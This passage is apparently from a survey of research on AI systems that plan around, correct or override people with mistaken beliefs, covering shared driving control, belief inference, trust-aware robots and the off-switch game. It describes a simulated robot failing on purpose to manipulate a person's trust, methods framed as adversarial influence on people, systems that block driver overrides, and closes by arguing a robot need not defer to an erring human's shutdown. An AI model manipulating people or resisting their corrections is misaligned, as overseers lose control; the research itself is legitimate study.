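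A designer can use this difference as a safeguard. Predicting a person's full response to any one policy takes little computation, so the designer can score the algorithm's policy, the naive policy and the obedient policy under the true model and keep the one with the highest score. At the junction, this check would have raised the result from 3.90 to 4.90.

Two other search methods are hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements to a policy, and branch and bound, which finds the best policy by ruling out groups of policies that can't contain it. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2021) uses both for people who carry out a policy themselves but may mistake one state for another. At the junction, hill climbing that changed one decision at a time would get stuck at 3.90, because the AI has to change both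 the route and the lane to do better. If it started from the obedient policy, it would already have 4.90.

### The two simulations

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small tasks. In the highway task, a car travels to a destination in one of several lanes, and the faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. In the food-and-shelter task, which they adapted from work by Guo and others, the AI and the person share control of a character on a 5 × 5 grid. The character has to find food, which appears at random in one of five places, and maintain a shelter that may otherwise collapse.

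| | Multilane highway | Food and shelter |
|---|---|---|
| The person's error | Overestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50 | Overestimates the chance of errors, especially in diagonal moves |
| Range of rewards | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 |
| Range of the cost setting | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Error setting while the cost varied | 25 | 0.25 |
| Cost setting while the error varied | 0.15 | 0.1 |

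In the food-and-shelter task, the higher the error setting, the closer the person comes to believing that all outcomes are equally likely. Both tasks ran for 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward at the end counted for about 0.6 per cent as much as the same reward at the start.

They compared six policies:

| Policy | What the AI does | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| Opt | Uses the true model | The true model |
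| Pure | Plans for the person's false beliefs without randomising | A wrong model |
| Mixed | Plans for the person's false beliefs and may randomise | A wrong model |
| Stat | Repeats one rule, the best that Pure used in its first 25 steps | A wrong model |
| Naive | Assumes that the person's model is correct | A wrong model |
| Human | Adopts the person's wrong model | A wrong model |

The Human policy is equivalent to giving the person full control with no penalty for overrides, so it corresponds to the obedient AI in the lane example.

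Pure, Mixed and Stat all did considerably better than Naive and Human. Their advantage comes from information about the person's beliefs, since Naive uses the same correct model of the task. The three policies came close to Opt when the person's error was small and fell further behind as the error grew.

At low intervention costs, Naive did worse than Human. The person overrode the naive AI to follow her own plan, so the pair got the results of her wrong model and also incurred the intervention costs. Giving an AI a more accurate model can therefore make results worse if the AI assumes that the person shares it.

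As overriding became more expensive, every policy except Human approached Opt, because the person stepped in less often. The lane example shows how this happens:

| Penalty for an override | Naive | Obedient | Best guiding mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 3.90 | 4.90 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 4.90 | 8.35 |
| 5 | 8.90 | 4.90 | 8.90 |

As the penalty for overriding rises, the naive result gets worse at first, because the driver still overrides and incurs a larger penalty each time. It jumps to 8.90 once the penalty is high enough to stop her. In this example, guidance is most useful when the penalty is moderate.

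The highway simulation can't isolate this effect because one setting controls both the penalty for an override and the penalty for driving slowly in a safer lane. The food-and-shelter simulation varies only the intervention penalty, so it is better evidence of that penalty's effect.

Mixed did slightly better than Pure. Randomising helps most when the person won't accept any single compromise. If the driver in the lane example overestimated the risks by a factor of 25, she would tolerate only the slow lane, giving a result of 4.90. The AI could raise this to 5.42 by choosing the middle lane about 19 per cent of the time, provided that she accepted the mixture before seeing which lane it had picked.

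Stat performed about as well as Pure, which suggests that the algorithm usually settles on one stable rule in these tasks. That would help in a real product, because a driver can learn a stable rule, such as "it keeps to the middle lane", much more easily than one that changes at every step.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues present these results in plots, without a table of scores, so readers can only roughly estimate the size of each advantage. No human subjects took part. The simulated person was a calculation that always chose the best response according to a wrong model, and the AI received an exact copy of that model. The simulations show that the algorithm can find useful policies when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence about how real people would react.

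### The reviewers' objections

In their published reviews, the three reviewers of Dimitrakakis and colleagues' paper found the problem interesting but had doubts about the solution. Besides the doubts about the bounds, one reviewer complained that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to come close to the best policy. The published paper doesn't provide such a guarantee, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues admit in it that the algorithm may never settle on a stable rule and that the best continuation may depend on earlier decisions. The junction example suggests that the objection matters in practice, since one extra step made the algorithm do worse than obedience.

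Another reviewer asked how backward induction could work, since a later stage in many games has several equilibria with different values, and it is unclear which value to carry back. The AI's commitment mostly resolves this problem, because the AI selects the response and only ties remain ambiguous. The reviewer also asked how a policy that never randomises could be nearly optimal. The paper supports this only with experiments, in which Pure came close to Mixed in the two tasks. The same reviewer noticed that a formula added the intervention cost instead of subtracting it, and the published version has the correct sign.

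The criticism that the tasks are too simple remains unanswered. One reviewer thought that a small set of discrete states and actions was too far from real driving to justify giving up exact theory, and another wanted tests on real-world data. Dimitrakakis and colleagues say that their method can't usefully handle continuous states and actions. If engineers described a car and its neighbours by ten quantities, such as positions and speeds, and divided each into 20 levels, they would need 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, states, with several linear programmes for each state at every step.

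### Deep learning in place of tables

Three of the four original researchers later replaced the table of states with a neural network. *Learning Robust Helpful Behaviors in Two-Player Cooperative Atari Environments* (Tylkin, Radanovic and Parkes, 2021) uses a version of the video game Space Invaders in which two players share a score. The researchers trained a helper with a partner of medium skill, then paired it with other AIs and with ten people.

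| Teammate | Score with a medium-skill AI | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-skill AI | 1,134 | 704 |
| Expert AI | 963 | 545 |
| Helper | 2,434 | 1,547 |
| Helper with less training | 2,148 | 1,083 |

The expert was a worse teammate than the medium-skill AI, even though it was the better player. This fits the 2017 finding that a more accurate AI can reduce the joint result if it ignores its partner's limitations. Encouragingly, a helper trained only with an AI improved people's scores, although ten people is a small sample.

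However, the helper learned to play around a partner whose behaviour was fixed during training. It did not have to predict how the partner would react to its policy, and nobody modelled the partner's beliefs. A poster by Tylkin and colleagues adds an AI that can override its partner for a penalty, and this AI scored higher still. *More Than Irrational* (2025) is closer to the 2017 problem in one respect, because its assistant plans around a person's biased beliefs. But there too the AI, rather than the person, intervenes and incurs the penalty.

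In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) include a follower who adapts to the leader. They prove that a leader learning by trial and error can fail if the follower jumps straight to her best response. They solve this by letting the leader observe the follower's adaptation and scoring the leader's policy only after the follower has finished adapting. They used this approach on a task built from an Atari game, far larger than the grids of 2017. The players in their games have different rewards but the same beliefs about how the world works. In principle, an engineer could adapt the method by training the follower in a simulator based on the person's false beliefs and scoring the leader in an accurate one.

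A larger simulation's results depend on how accurately it models the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports a test of simulated people in a building game, where the assistant doesn't know what the person wants to build. Simulated people who chose nearly optimal actions predicted real people's actions poorly and built houses faster than real people did. The 2017 method also assumes that the person chooses the best action, though she judges what is best using her own false model, so this result is a reason to doubt the method's predictions.

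Some researchers replace the best-response assumption with a probability that the person will follow the machine. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) treats the person's behaviour as a weighted mixture of the algorithm's recommendation and her usual policy. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023), the probability depends on the situation and the advice, and the machine can also withhold advice.

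Suppose drivers in the logs accept the fast lane 5 per cent of the time and the middle lane 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they move to the slow lane at a penalty of 1. The fast lane is worth 0.05 × 8.90 + 0.95 × 3.90 = 4.15, and the middle lane 0.95 × 7.57 + 0.05 × 3.90 = 7.39. An ordinary planner can do this calculation without solving a game. But these probabilities can't represent the driver at the junction, who accepts the highway only if the car will use the slow lane later.

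### Payments and false beliefs

The closest successor to the 2017 algorithm uses payments to guide people. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, including Dimitrakakis, 2026), a principal delegates a task to an agent who has a false world model, and offers payments that depend on the outcome. The algorithm again works backwards and solves a linear programme for each action, but it looks for the cheapest payments that make the action attractive given the agent's beliefs. It can also learn those beliefs from the agent's choices.

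Yılmaz and colleagues tested it on randomly generated problems with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's beliefs were wrong, the principal promised higher payments but paid out less, and did better than with an agent who shared the principal's correct beliefs. For example, if the agent thinks an outcome has a 50 per cent chance but the true chance is 10 per cent, a bonus of 2 for that outcome is worth 1 to the agent and costs the principal 0.2 on average.

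The principal and the agent have different goals here, so the principal can profit from the agent's mistake. A similar calculation could therefore help a person or exploit her. *Research Spotlight*, a Saarland Informatics Campus summary of follow-up research to the 2017 paper, acknowledges this by calling one method "a form of an adversarial attack" on the person. In that method, the AI changes the rewards she faces or the effects her actions seem to have.

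### Continuous steering

Researchers mostly use different mathematics for continuous control. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) models a driver and an assistance system that turn the same steering wheel. The model describes the car with six numbers, including its sideways position and the angle of the wheel. The driver and the system each try to follow a reference path without using too much force.

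Their method also works backwards from the end, but it doesn't need a table of states. Because the car's equations are linear and the costs depend on squared errors, a 6 × 6 matrix is enough to calculate the cost of any state at a given moment. This shortcut is hard to apply to the lane example, where a crash is a sudden, large loss.

In lane-change tests with a human driver, adjusting the system's share of control to the driver's performance reduced steering effort and deviations from the path, compared with conventional ways of handing over control. The system helps more when the driver strays from the path, so it implicitly treats the path as correct. If the driver left it to avoid an obstacle that the sensors had missed, the extra help would oppose her steering. Shehmar and colleagues do not model false beliefs, so their tests show that shared steering can work with real people but not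 that a car can guide a mistaken driver.

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) models unpredictable drivers as switching at random between modes of behaviour. It also describes earlier work that reverses the roles used in the 2017 work, so that the driver leads and the automation follows her intended path. Putting the machine in the lead takes more computation. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the robot typically has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, because it must work out the person's best response to every plan it considers.

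As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a guiding policy on real drivers or home robot users with false beliefs about the risks. A driving simulator would be a good place to start. Experimenters could mislead participants about how often the car crashes in each lane, then compare how often they override a car that takes the fast lane and one that keeps to the middle.

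## Estimating what the person believes and how that changes

In the lane example, the AI could pick the middle lane because it knew the driver overestimated every crash risk tenfold. A real car has to estimate that figure from the driver's behavior, and the figure may change as she gets used to the car.

### Inferring a belief from overrides

An AI can list some beliefs that the person might hold, calculate how likely each one makes her actions, and favour those that fit best. Duroselle (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design*, tried this during an internship with the team behind the 2017 model. He first assumed that people always do what is best by their own beliefs. In his simulations, that assumption ruled out every randomly generated candidate, since none of them explained every action. He got further by assuming that people usually choose well but sometimes slip:

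probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the value is what the person expects from the action, given her own beliefs. At β = 0 she acts at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the action she thinks is best. In a tiny simulated world with two candidate beliefs, 200 observed actions were usually enough to identify which one the person held.

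The same calculation works for the lane example. Suppose the AI thinks the driver is equally likely to overestimate the risks by a factor of 3, 10 or 25, and that β is 1. On the first trip, the AI takes the fast lane, and she overrides it and moves to the slow lane. On the second trip, it takes the middle lane, and she does not intervene.

| Driver's overestimate | At the start | After she overrides the fast lane | After she also accepts the middle lane |
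|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33.3% | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 33.3% | 35.3% | 90.5% |
| 25 times | 33.3% | 62.5% | 3.6% |

The override alone suggests the wrong estimate of the driver's beliefs, because a driver who overestimated the risks 25-fold would be even more likely to move to the slow lane. Her inaction on the second trip corrects the estimate, so a company that logs only overrides would miss the more informative of the two observations.

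The AI doesn't have to be sure of the answer before it tries the middle lane. After the first trip, it estimates only about a 26 per cent chance that she will accept that lane. The middle lane's expected true value on the next trip is about 4.9, against 5.1 for the slow lane. But if she accepts it, the middle lane should be worth about 1 more than the slow lane on each later trip, so trying it makes sense with a regular commuter. The earlier preprint by Dimitrakakis and colleagues also found that an estimate can be useful before it is accurate.

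### Beliefs about motion and lapses of memory

A short list can cover a driver's beliefs about three crash risks, but not her beliefs about how a machine moves. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method that can search a continuous range of beliefs:

1. Record the person doing several tasks whose goals are known.
2. Guess how she thinks each action changes the state.
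3. Calculate the value of every action as if that guess were true.
4. Adjust the guess to make the actions she took more probable.

The value in step 3 is

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and the average is over the next states that the person expects. In practice, the algorithm adjusts the guess and the values together and penalises any mismatch between them. It can't simply look at what happened after each action, because she acted on what she thought would happen.

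One task is not enough to identify her beliefs. If she always steers towards the same target, the algorithm can explain anything she does as a belief that every button leads straight there. With several targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain all her routes, which rules out that explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting her expected outcomes to things the machine can do, as if she had mixed up its buttons. This helped when a simulated user mixed them up in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from place to place.

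In one simulation, the user believed that the arrow keys set an object's speed, but they actually set its acceleration. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user ignored inertia. But it had 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, far more than a household robot could collect from its owner.

Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in varying order. The landing site was in one of nine places. To limit the search, the algorithm chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics. It found that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistance therefore worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, and fired whichever thruster would take it there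 in the real one.

People landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This shows that the estimate was useful, but not that players actually believed it. Someone who knew exactly how fast the craft fell, but couldn't press the keys quickly enough, would also have played better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The difference matters to a designer because explaining the real physics to such a person would not change how she plays.

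A person who understands the machine perfectly can also make a mistake because she has forgotten something about its surroundings. An owner might stop a robot from opening a drawer because she has forgotten that she took the knives out of it. *More Than Irrational* models forgetting with a simulated person in a maze, who has to look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to the matching exit. At each step she may forget what she saw. The AI watches her movements and keeps many guesses about both how quickly she forgets and what she currently remembers.

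After 100 steps, the AI's average estimate of the forgetting rate was off by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI took a while to distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6, because the two can produce similar movements. An assistant that used these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. But the simulated people forgot in exactly the way the AI assumed, which makes the task much easier than it would be with a real owner.

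### Telling a false belief from a different preference

The estimates so far assume that the AI knows the person's goal. If it doesn't, it has to consider beliefs and goals together. *Multi-view* models and reward-learning models each fix one of the two, but *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring both. In simplified form, it is

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal, beliefs) × product of P(action | goal, beliefs)

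where the product covers all the actions observed so far. The AI gives each combination of goal and beliefs a starting weight, then multiplies the weight by the probability of each new action. (The 2024 work then simplifies the formula by assuming that the person has perfect knowledge of her surroundings, which an AI that plans for false beliefs can't do.)

The lane example shows how hard this is. The cautious driver described earlier knows the true risks but scores a crash at −1,000. That driver values the fast, middle and slow lanes at −0.10, 3.97 and 4.00, while the misinformed driver values them at −1.00, 3.68 and 3.95. These values are close enough that both drivers react to each lane in the same way, although only the misinformed driver's override is mistaken. If the AI starts with even odds on the two drivers and sees the same two trips as before, its odds move only to 51 to 49, because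 ten times the risk and ten times the harm produce nearly the same expected loss.

The AI can partly avoid the problem when choosing a lane. The middle lane is the best single choice for the misinformed driver, and it is worth only 0.03 less to the cautious driver than her favourite. But the random mixture, which uses the fast lane on about 15 per cent of trips, is worth only about 3.36 to the cautious driver, though she would tolerate it. An AI that is unsure why someone intervenes should prefer a policy that works reasonably well under both explanations.

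To separate the explanations, the designer has to change either the risk or the harm and keep the other fixed. Suppose a robot has a 1 per cent chance of dropping whatever it carries, and stopping it takes its owner 1 unit of effort. One owner thinks the chance is 10 per cent and values a wine glass at 100. Another knows the true chance but values the glass at 1,000, because it belonged to her grandmother. Both expect a loss of 10 and stop the robot. If the robot then picks up a vase that both value at 50, the first owner expects a loss of 5 and stops it again, while the second expects a loss of 0.5 and lets it carry on.

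Duroselle's simulations support varying the situation. He applied a standard reward-learning method, which assumed that people's beliefs were correct, to the actions of simulated people with false beliefs. When the data covered responses to only a few AI policies, the method could find a reward that explained them. But in every simulation, he could find a set of AI policies for which no reward explained all the responses. Some pairs of false beliefs still produced the same behaviour in every situation, so he proposed predicting what the person will do without trying to identify her exact beliefs.

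Asking the driver can be quicker. If the AI asks how many of 1,000 fast-lane trips would end in a crash, the misinformed driver should answer 100 and the cautious driver 10. Few people can judge small probabilities this precisely, but the AI only needs to distinguish answers that differ by a factor of ten.

The car could also show the driver its crash record. If the misinformed driver believes the record, she will now value the fast lane at 8.90 and stop overriding, while the cautious driver will keep overriding. A driver who distrusts the manufacturer's figures will also keep overriding, so stopping is stronger evidence of a false belief than continuing is of a different preference.

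Learning a person's beliefs and goals together from behaviour alone works less well than first learning their beliefs from tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues compared the two approaches using a misinformed simulated user. Learning both together identified what the user wanted better than chance, but much worse than their method of learning beliefs first. They relate this to a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann on how hard it is to deduce a person's preferences and rationality together. A robot could likewise learn first from chores whose purpose is obvious, such as carrying a cup to a table, and only then from chores where the owner's wishes are unclear.

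### When the person changes from trip to trip

A driver may override a new car constantly in the first week and hardly ever by the third month. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies such changes in behaviour without modelling the person's beliefs. The AI and the person do the same task together T times. Before each attempt, or *episode*, the AI commits to a policy without knowing what the person will do. Afterwards, it sees the policy the person followed and updates its own.

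They measure success by *regret*, the difference between the reward that the best single fixed policy would have earned and the reward that the AI's changing policies did earn:

R(T) = max over π of the sum of [η_t(π) − η_t(π_t)]

Here η_t(π) is the average reward per step when the AI follows π and the person behaves as she did in episode t. π_t is the policy the AI used in that episode. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

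The guarantee depends on how fast the person changes. If her policy shifts between episodes by at most the order of T^(−α), for some α above zero, then regret is at most of the order of

T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4)

With α = 1, the exponent is 4/7, so ten times as many trips cut the bound on the average loss to about 37 per cent of its former size. But α = 1 is a strong condition, because it requires all her changes added together to stay within a fixed limit, however many trips she takes. With α = 0.5, ten times as many trips cut the bound only to about 61 per cent.

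The algorithm relies on recent episodes because the person has changed since the older ones. The simplest version starts afresh at regular intervals, but this makes the AI's behaviour change abruptly, which may provoke a driver. To make the change gradual, Radanovic and colleagues average the policies derived from the last episode, the last two, the last three and so on, up to a set limit.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a good result, because even the best fixed policy may do badly with a person who behaves badly. Radanovic and colleagues add a condition called *smoothness*. It requires an ideal pair of policies, π₁* for the AI and π₂* for the person, such that for every other pair, π₁ and π₂,

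η(π₁*, π₂) ≥ λ · η(π₁*, π₂*) − μ · η(π₁, π₂)

Roughly, if the AI does its half of the ideal plan, the person can't lose all of the reward by failing to do hers. Over many long episodes, the pair then gets at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible reward, which is 75 per cent when λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2.

This condition is hard to meet when the person has a full override. Suppose she overrides at every step and always picks the worst action. The AI's policy then makes no difference, so the inequality can hold only if λ/(1 + μ) is no more than the share of the best reward that she still gets. For a driver who could steer into a wall, that share is close to zero, and so is the guarantee, although the limit on regret still applies.

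If the person's changes don't get smaller as the number of episodes grows (α = 0), the problem probably has no efficient solution. Radanovic and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm with slowly growing regret would also solve a version of a puzzle about finding which hidden set of bits decides whether an answer is odd or even, when some of the answers are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can solve this puzzle, and cryptographers rely on that belief.

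The AI must also see the person's whole policy after each episode, including what she would have done in situations that never arose. For example, it can't learn how a driver reacts to ice by watching her commute in summer. The model of her beliefs could predict her behaviour in new situations, if it is accurate.

### How the order of work affects trust

An owner's trust in a robot is partly a belief about how likely it is to succeed, so her trust can change each time she sees it succeed or fail. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that models these changes as it clears three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself.

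| Object | Score if the robot succeeds | Score if it fails | Score if the person intervenes | Chance of success at which it pays to let the robot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | Above 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | Above 75% |

The last column follows from the scores. A person who thinks the robot has a 60 per cent chance of success with each object should let it take the bottles but stop it from taking the can or the glass.

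Chen and colleagues' robot takes the bottles before the glass, so that people see it succeed before it tries anything fragile. A robot that ignored trust would take the glass first, because it earns the highest score. To predict people's reactions, the robot uses a model based on questionnaire answers from 222 people, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each step. It estimates new users' trust from their actions and its own results, without asking them.

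Two experiments compared the two robots. In the first, 201 people watched videos online. The second took place in a laboratory with 20 people and a real arm. The robot never failed in either experiment.

| | Online (201 people) | Real robot (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The team scored significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both experiments. The laboratory percentages are uncertain because each group had ten people and each person saw the glass only once. These interventions were needless rather than mistaken under the definition used for cars, since a person could put the glass away safely and the robot's extra points represented the effort she would save.

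The two groups did not differ significantly in how their average trust changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more, so people who let the robot take the glass at the start were especially impressed. The bottles-first robot did better because it reached for the glass when trust was already high. Trust explained only part of people's behaviour. Adding it to the model improved the fit slightly but required more adjustable parameters.

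Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time, so the person should intervene. The best plan was to reach for the can first, as a test. If the simulated person let it continue, the robot inferred that she trusted it too much and dropped the bottles on purpose, so that she would stop it from taking the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. No human participants experienced the deliberate failures, which raise a question of consent. A robot that can speak could instead tell the person that it often drops glasses.

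*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model to plan a robot's movements when low trust may lead a person to take over. Both models represent trust in the whole robot as a single number. Seeing a robot carry bottles may lead an owner to trust it with bottles but never with glasses, so a maker should check whether trust carries over from one task to another.

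### Correcting the belief

A guiding policy works around a person's false belief, but an AI can also try to change the belief. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) treats an explanation as a way to bring the person's model closer to the AI's when no good plan would make sense to her given her current model.

The lane example shows when an explanation is worthwhile. If the driver learns the true risk in the fast lane, she will accept that lane, and each trip will be worth 8.90 instead of the 7.57 she gets in the middle lane. If the explanation takes 10 units of her time and attention, the total gain will exceed that after eight trips. Explaining therefore makes sense for a commuter but not for someone who rents the car for a weekend.

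Too many explanations may wear out the person's patience. *When not to help* (2025) models an AI that decides at each step whether to advise a person who may ignore it. The AI's advice is always right, which simplifies the problem. A real car would also have to account for how much less willing the person would be to listen after one piece of bad advice.

People also learn from experience, and the AI's choices affect what they experience. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risks are ten times the true figures and a 10 per cent chance that the true figures are right. Each uneventful trip makes the true figures a little more plausible to her. If she updates her beliefs by the laws of probability, she will accept the fast lane after 28 uneventful trips in that lane, 73 in the middle lane or 294 in the slow lane. But she won't leave the car in the fast lane long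 enough to learn there. Using the middle lane therefore gives a better result than obeying her, and it also corrects her belief about four times as fast.

On real roads, crashes are much rarer than in this example. If the true risk were one in a million per trip and she thought it was ten in a million, the same change of mind would take about 300,000 uneventful trips. A driver therefore can't learn the risk of a fatal crash from experience, the way an owner can learn how often her robot drops cups, and needs statistics she trusts instead.

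People may not update their beliefs by the laws of probability. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) therefore learn the updating rule from recordings of beginners. The rule predicts a person's next beliefs from her initial ones and from what she has done and seen, and the robot plans actions to bring those beliefs closer to reality. To keep the calculations manageable, the method approximates the robot's motion with linear equations and the person's goal with squared errors. In a user study, a robot arm with seven joints used the method to help people learn to control it remotely. Tian and colleagues describe influencing human learning as an open problem.

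People may not learn if a machine prevents all their errors. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for people learning to fly a simulated racing drone through gates. The coach blends the learner's commands with those of an expert AI, and varies the AI's share according to her estimated skill and the drone's position. It is meant to improve how well she would fly alone, so it sometimes lets her fail.

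They assigned 33 people to three coaches and tested them on two laps before and two laps after about 40 minutes of training.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts its help to the learner | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Reduces its help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Makes only the corrections needed for safety and success | 6.2% | 1.11 |

Only the adaptive coach produced statistically significant improvements on both measures. But with 11 people per group, the differences between it and the other coaches were not significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16), so the ranking is only suggestive. The study also measured skill rather than beliefs, so learners may have understood the drone better or only become quicker with the controls.

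A car can't let a driver learn by crashing, but it could let her practise in a simulator or, after a needless override, show her what it had detected and what it was about to do. More of a home robot's failures are harmless, so it could let its owner learn by steering it badly while it carries a cushion.

### Learning from mistaken corrections

Companies can use interventions as training data, reasonably assuming that people usually step in because the machine did something wrong. A mistaken correction then trains the machine to change behavior that was correct.

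Suppose a car estimates how bad its driver thinks a crash is, and assumes that she knows the true risks. When the misinformed driver overrides its choice of the fast lane, the car may conclude that she scores a crash at −1,000 instead of −100. It then uses this score at a junction in town, where pulling out has a 0.2 per cent risk of a crash and waiting scores −1. With the correct score of −100, pulling out has an expected score of −0.2, so the car should go. With the learned score, the expected score is −2, so the car waits. If the driver judges town traffic correctly, she will press the accelerator, giving the car a second correction that contradicts the first.

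A mistaken intervention can keep a household robot's owner from discovering her mistake. If she stops the robot from taking a wine glass and it learns to leave glasses alone, she never sees it carry one safely. She goes on believing that it can't, and the robot collects no new evidence that avoiding glasses is wrong.

In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues studied a user who had mixed up the controls. A standard reward-learning method learned the wrong goal because it assumed the user understood the controls. When they first estimated what the user thought each control did and gave that estimate to the same method, it learned the goal accurately. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped, because the user's errors were systematic and did not cancel out.

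The more recent methods can extend this to a person whose beliefs change. The 2024 formula allows for several combinations of goal and beliefs, so a single override need not determine the conclusion about what the person wants. The memory model in *More Than Irrational* also estimates what the person believed when they acted. A trainer could use this estimate to give less weight to a correction from an owner who had probably forgotten where the knives were. This use is still a proposal, because the model's published tests use simulated people and do not include training on corrections.

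Another option is to replay every override and train only on those that improved the result. This would remove the misinformed driver's move to the slow lane. But if the replay relies on what the car detected, it will also remove overrides made because the car missed something, which are the corrections the car most needs. Wang and Zhou's videos show vehicles that are missing from the recorded signals, and some of these would be missing from such a replay too.

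It is safer to check the scene against the video before the replay. If the car had missed something, the trainer should use the override to improve its perception. If the car had seen everything, the trainer still needs to find out whether the driver misjudged the risk or wanted a more cautious ride. A short question after the trip, such as "What did you think was about to happen?", would often settle this, and would take far less work than retraining a car that has learned to wait at every junction.

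## Deciding when the system may limit an override

If a car infers that its driver is reaching for the wheel because she overestimates the danger tenfold, it could ignore her instead of only planning around her overrides. Designers can make the machine always yield to the person, yield but plan around the overrides it expects, or block some of the person's inputs.

Always yielding to the person is the easiest option to explain, and it lets her correct errors that the machine can't detect, such as failing to see a cyclist. But it also lets every mistaken override take full effect. Planning around overrides prevents some of these mistakes and preserves her ability to override, though the AI needs a good estimate of her beliefs and enough time to act on it. Blocking the override is the only one of the three options that can help once a driver has pressed the wrong pedal.

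In *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested a mild form of blocking with eight drivers in a simulator. The drivers tried to overtake a slow truck on a two-way road. If another car was coming, the system turned the steering wheel back towards the right-hand lane with up to 8 newton-metres of torque. Near misses fell from 26 in 46 events to 13 in 41. In a second test, a motorcycle strayed into the car's lane and the system steered away with up to 12 newton-metres. Crashes fell from 7 in 72 events to 2 in 81.

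According to Marcano and colleagues, the steering motor needs more than 10 newton-metres to override the driver's intention, so the first system only made dangerous overtaking harder. One car left the road completely while the system was resisting an overtaking manoeuvre, which never happened in that test without the system. A single case can't show that the resistance caused this, but a driver and a system turning the wheel in opposite directions can easily lose control of the car.

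### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for yielding comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines whether a robot that could disable its own off switch would have any reason to leave it alone. The robot is considering an action worth U to a person. It has three options: act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

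The argument has four premises:

1. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person.
2. The robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.
3. The person knows which it is, and allows the action only if it is good for her.
4. Waiting for her decision costs nothing.

Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. She allows the action only if it is good and presses the switch only if it is bad, so a robot that wants only to benefit her does better by stopping when she presses it. Waiting is better even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good, because it loses nothing by waiting and learns from her decision.

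The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If a robot treats a press of the switch as a random event, it learns nothing from the press, so waiting can't beat the better of the other two options.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. One person always judges correctly whether to stop it, while another stops 30 per cent of good actions and fails to stop 10 per cent of bad ones.

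Acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Deferring to the perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Deferring to the erring judge: 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−20) = 6.1

The robot should defer to the first person but not to the second. The second person's correct stops save 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8 on average, while stopping every good action would lose 9. At her miss rate, deferring is therefore better only if she stops fewer than 1.8/9, or 20 per cent, of good actions.

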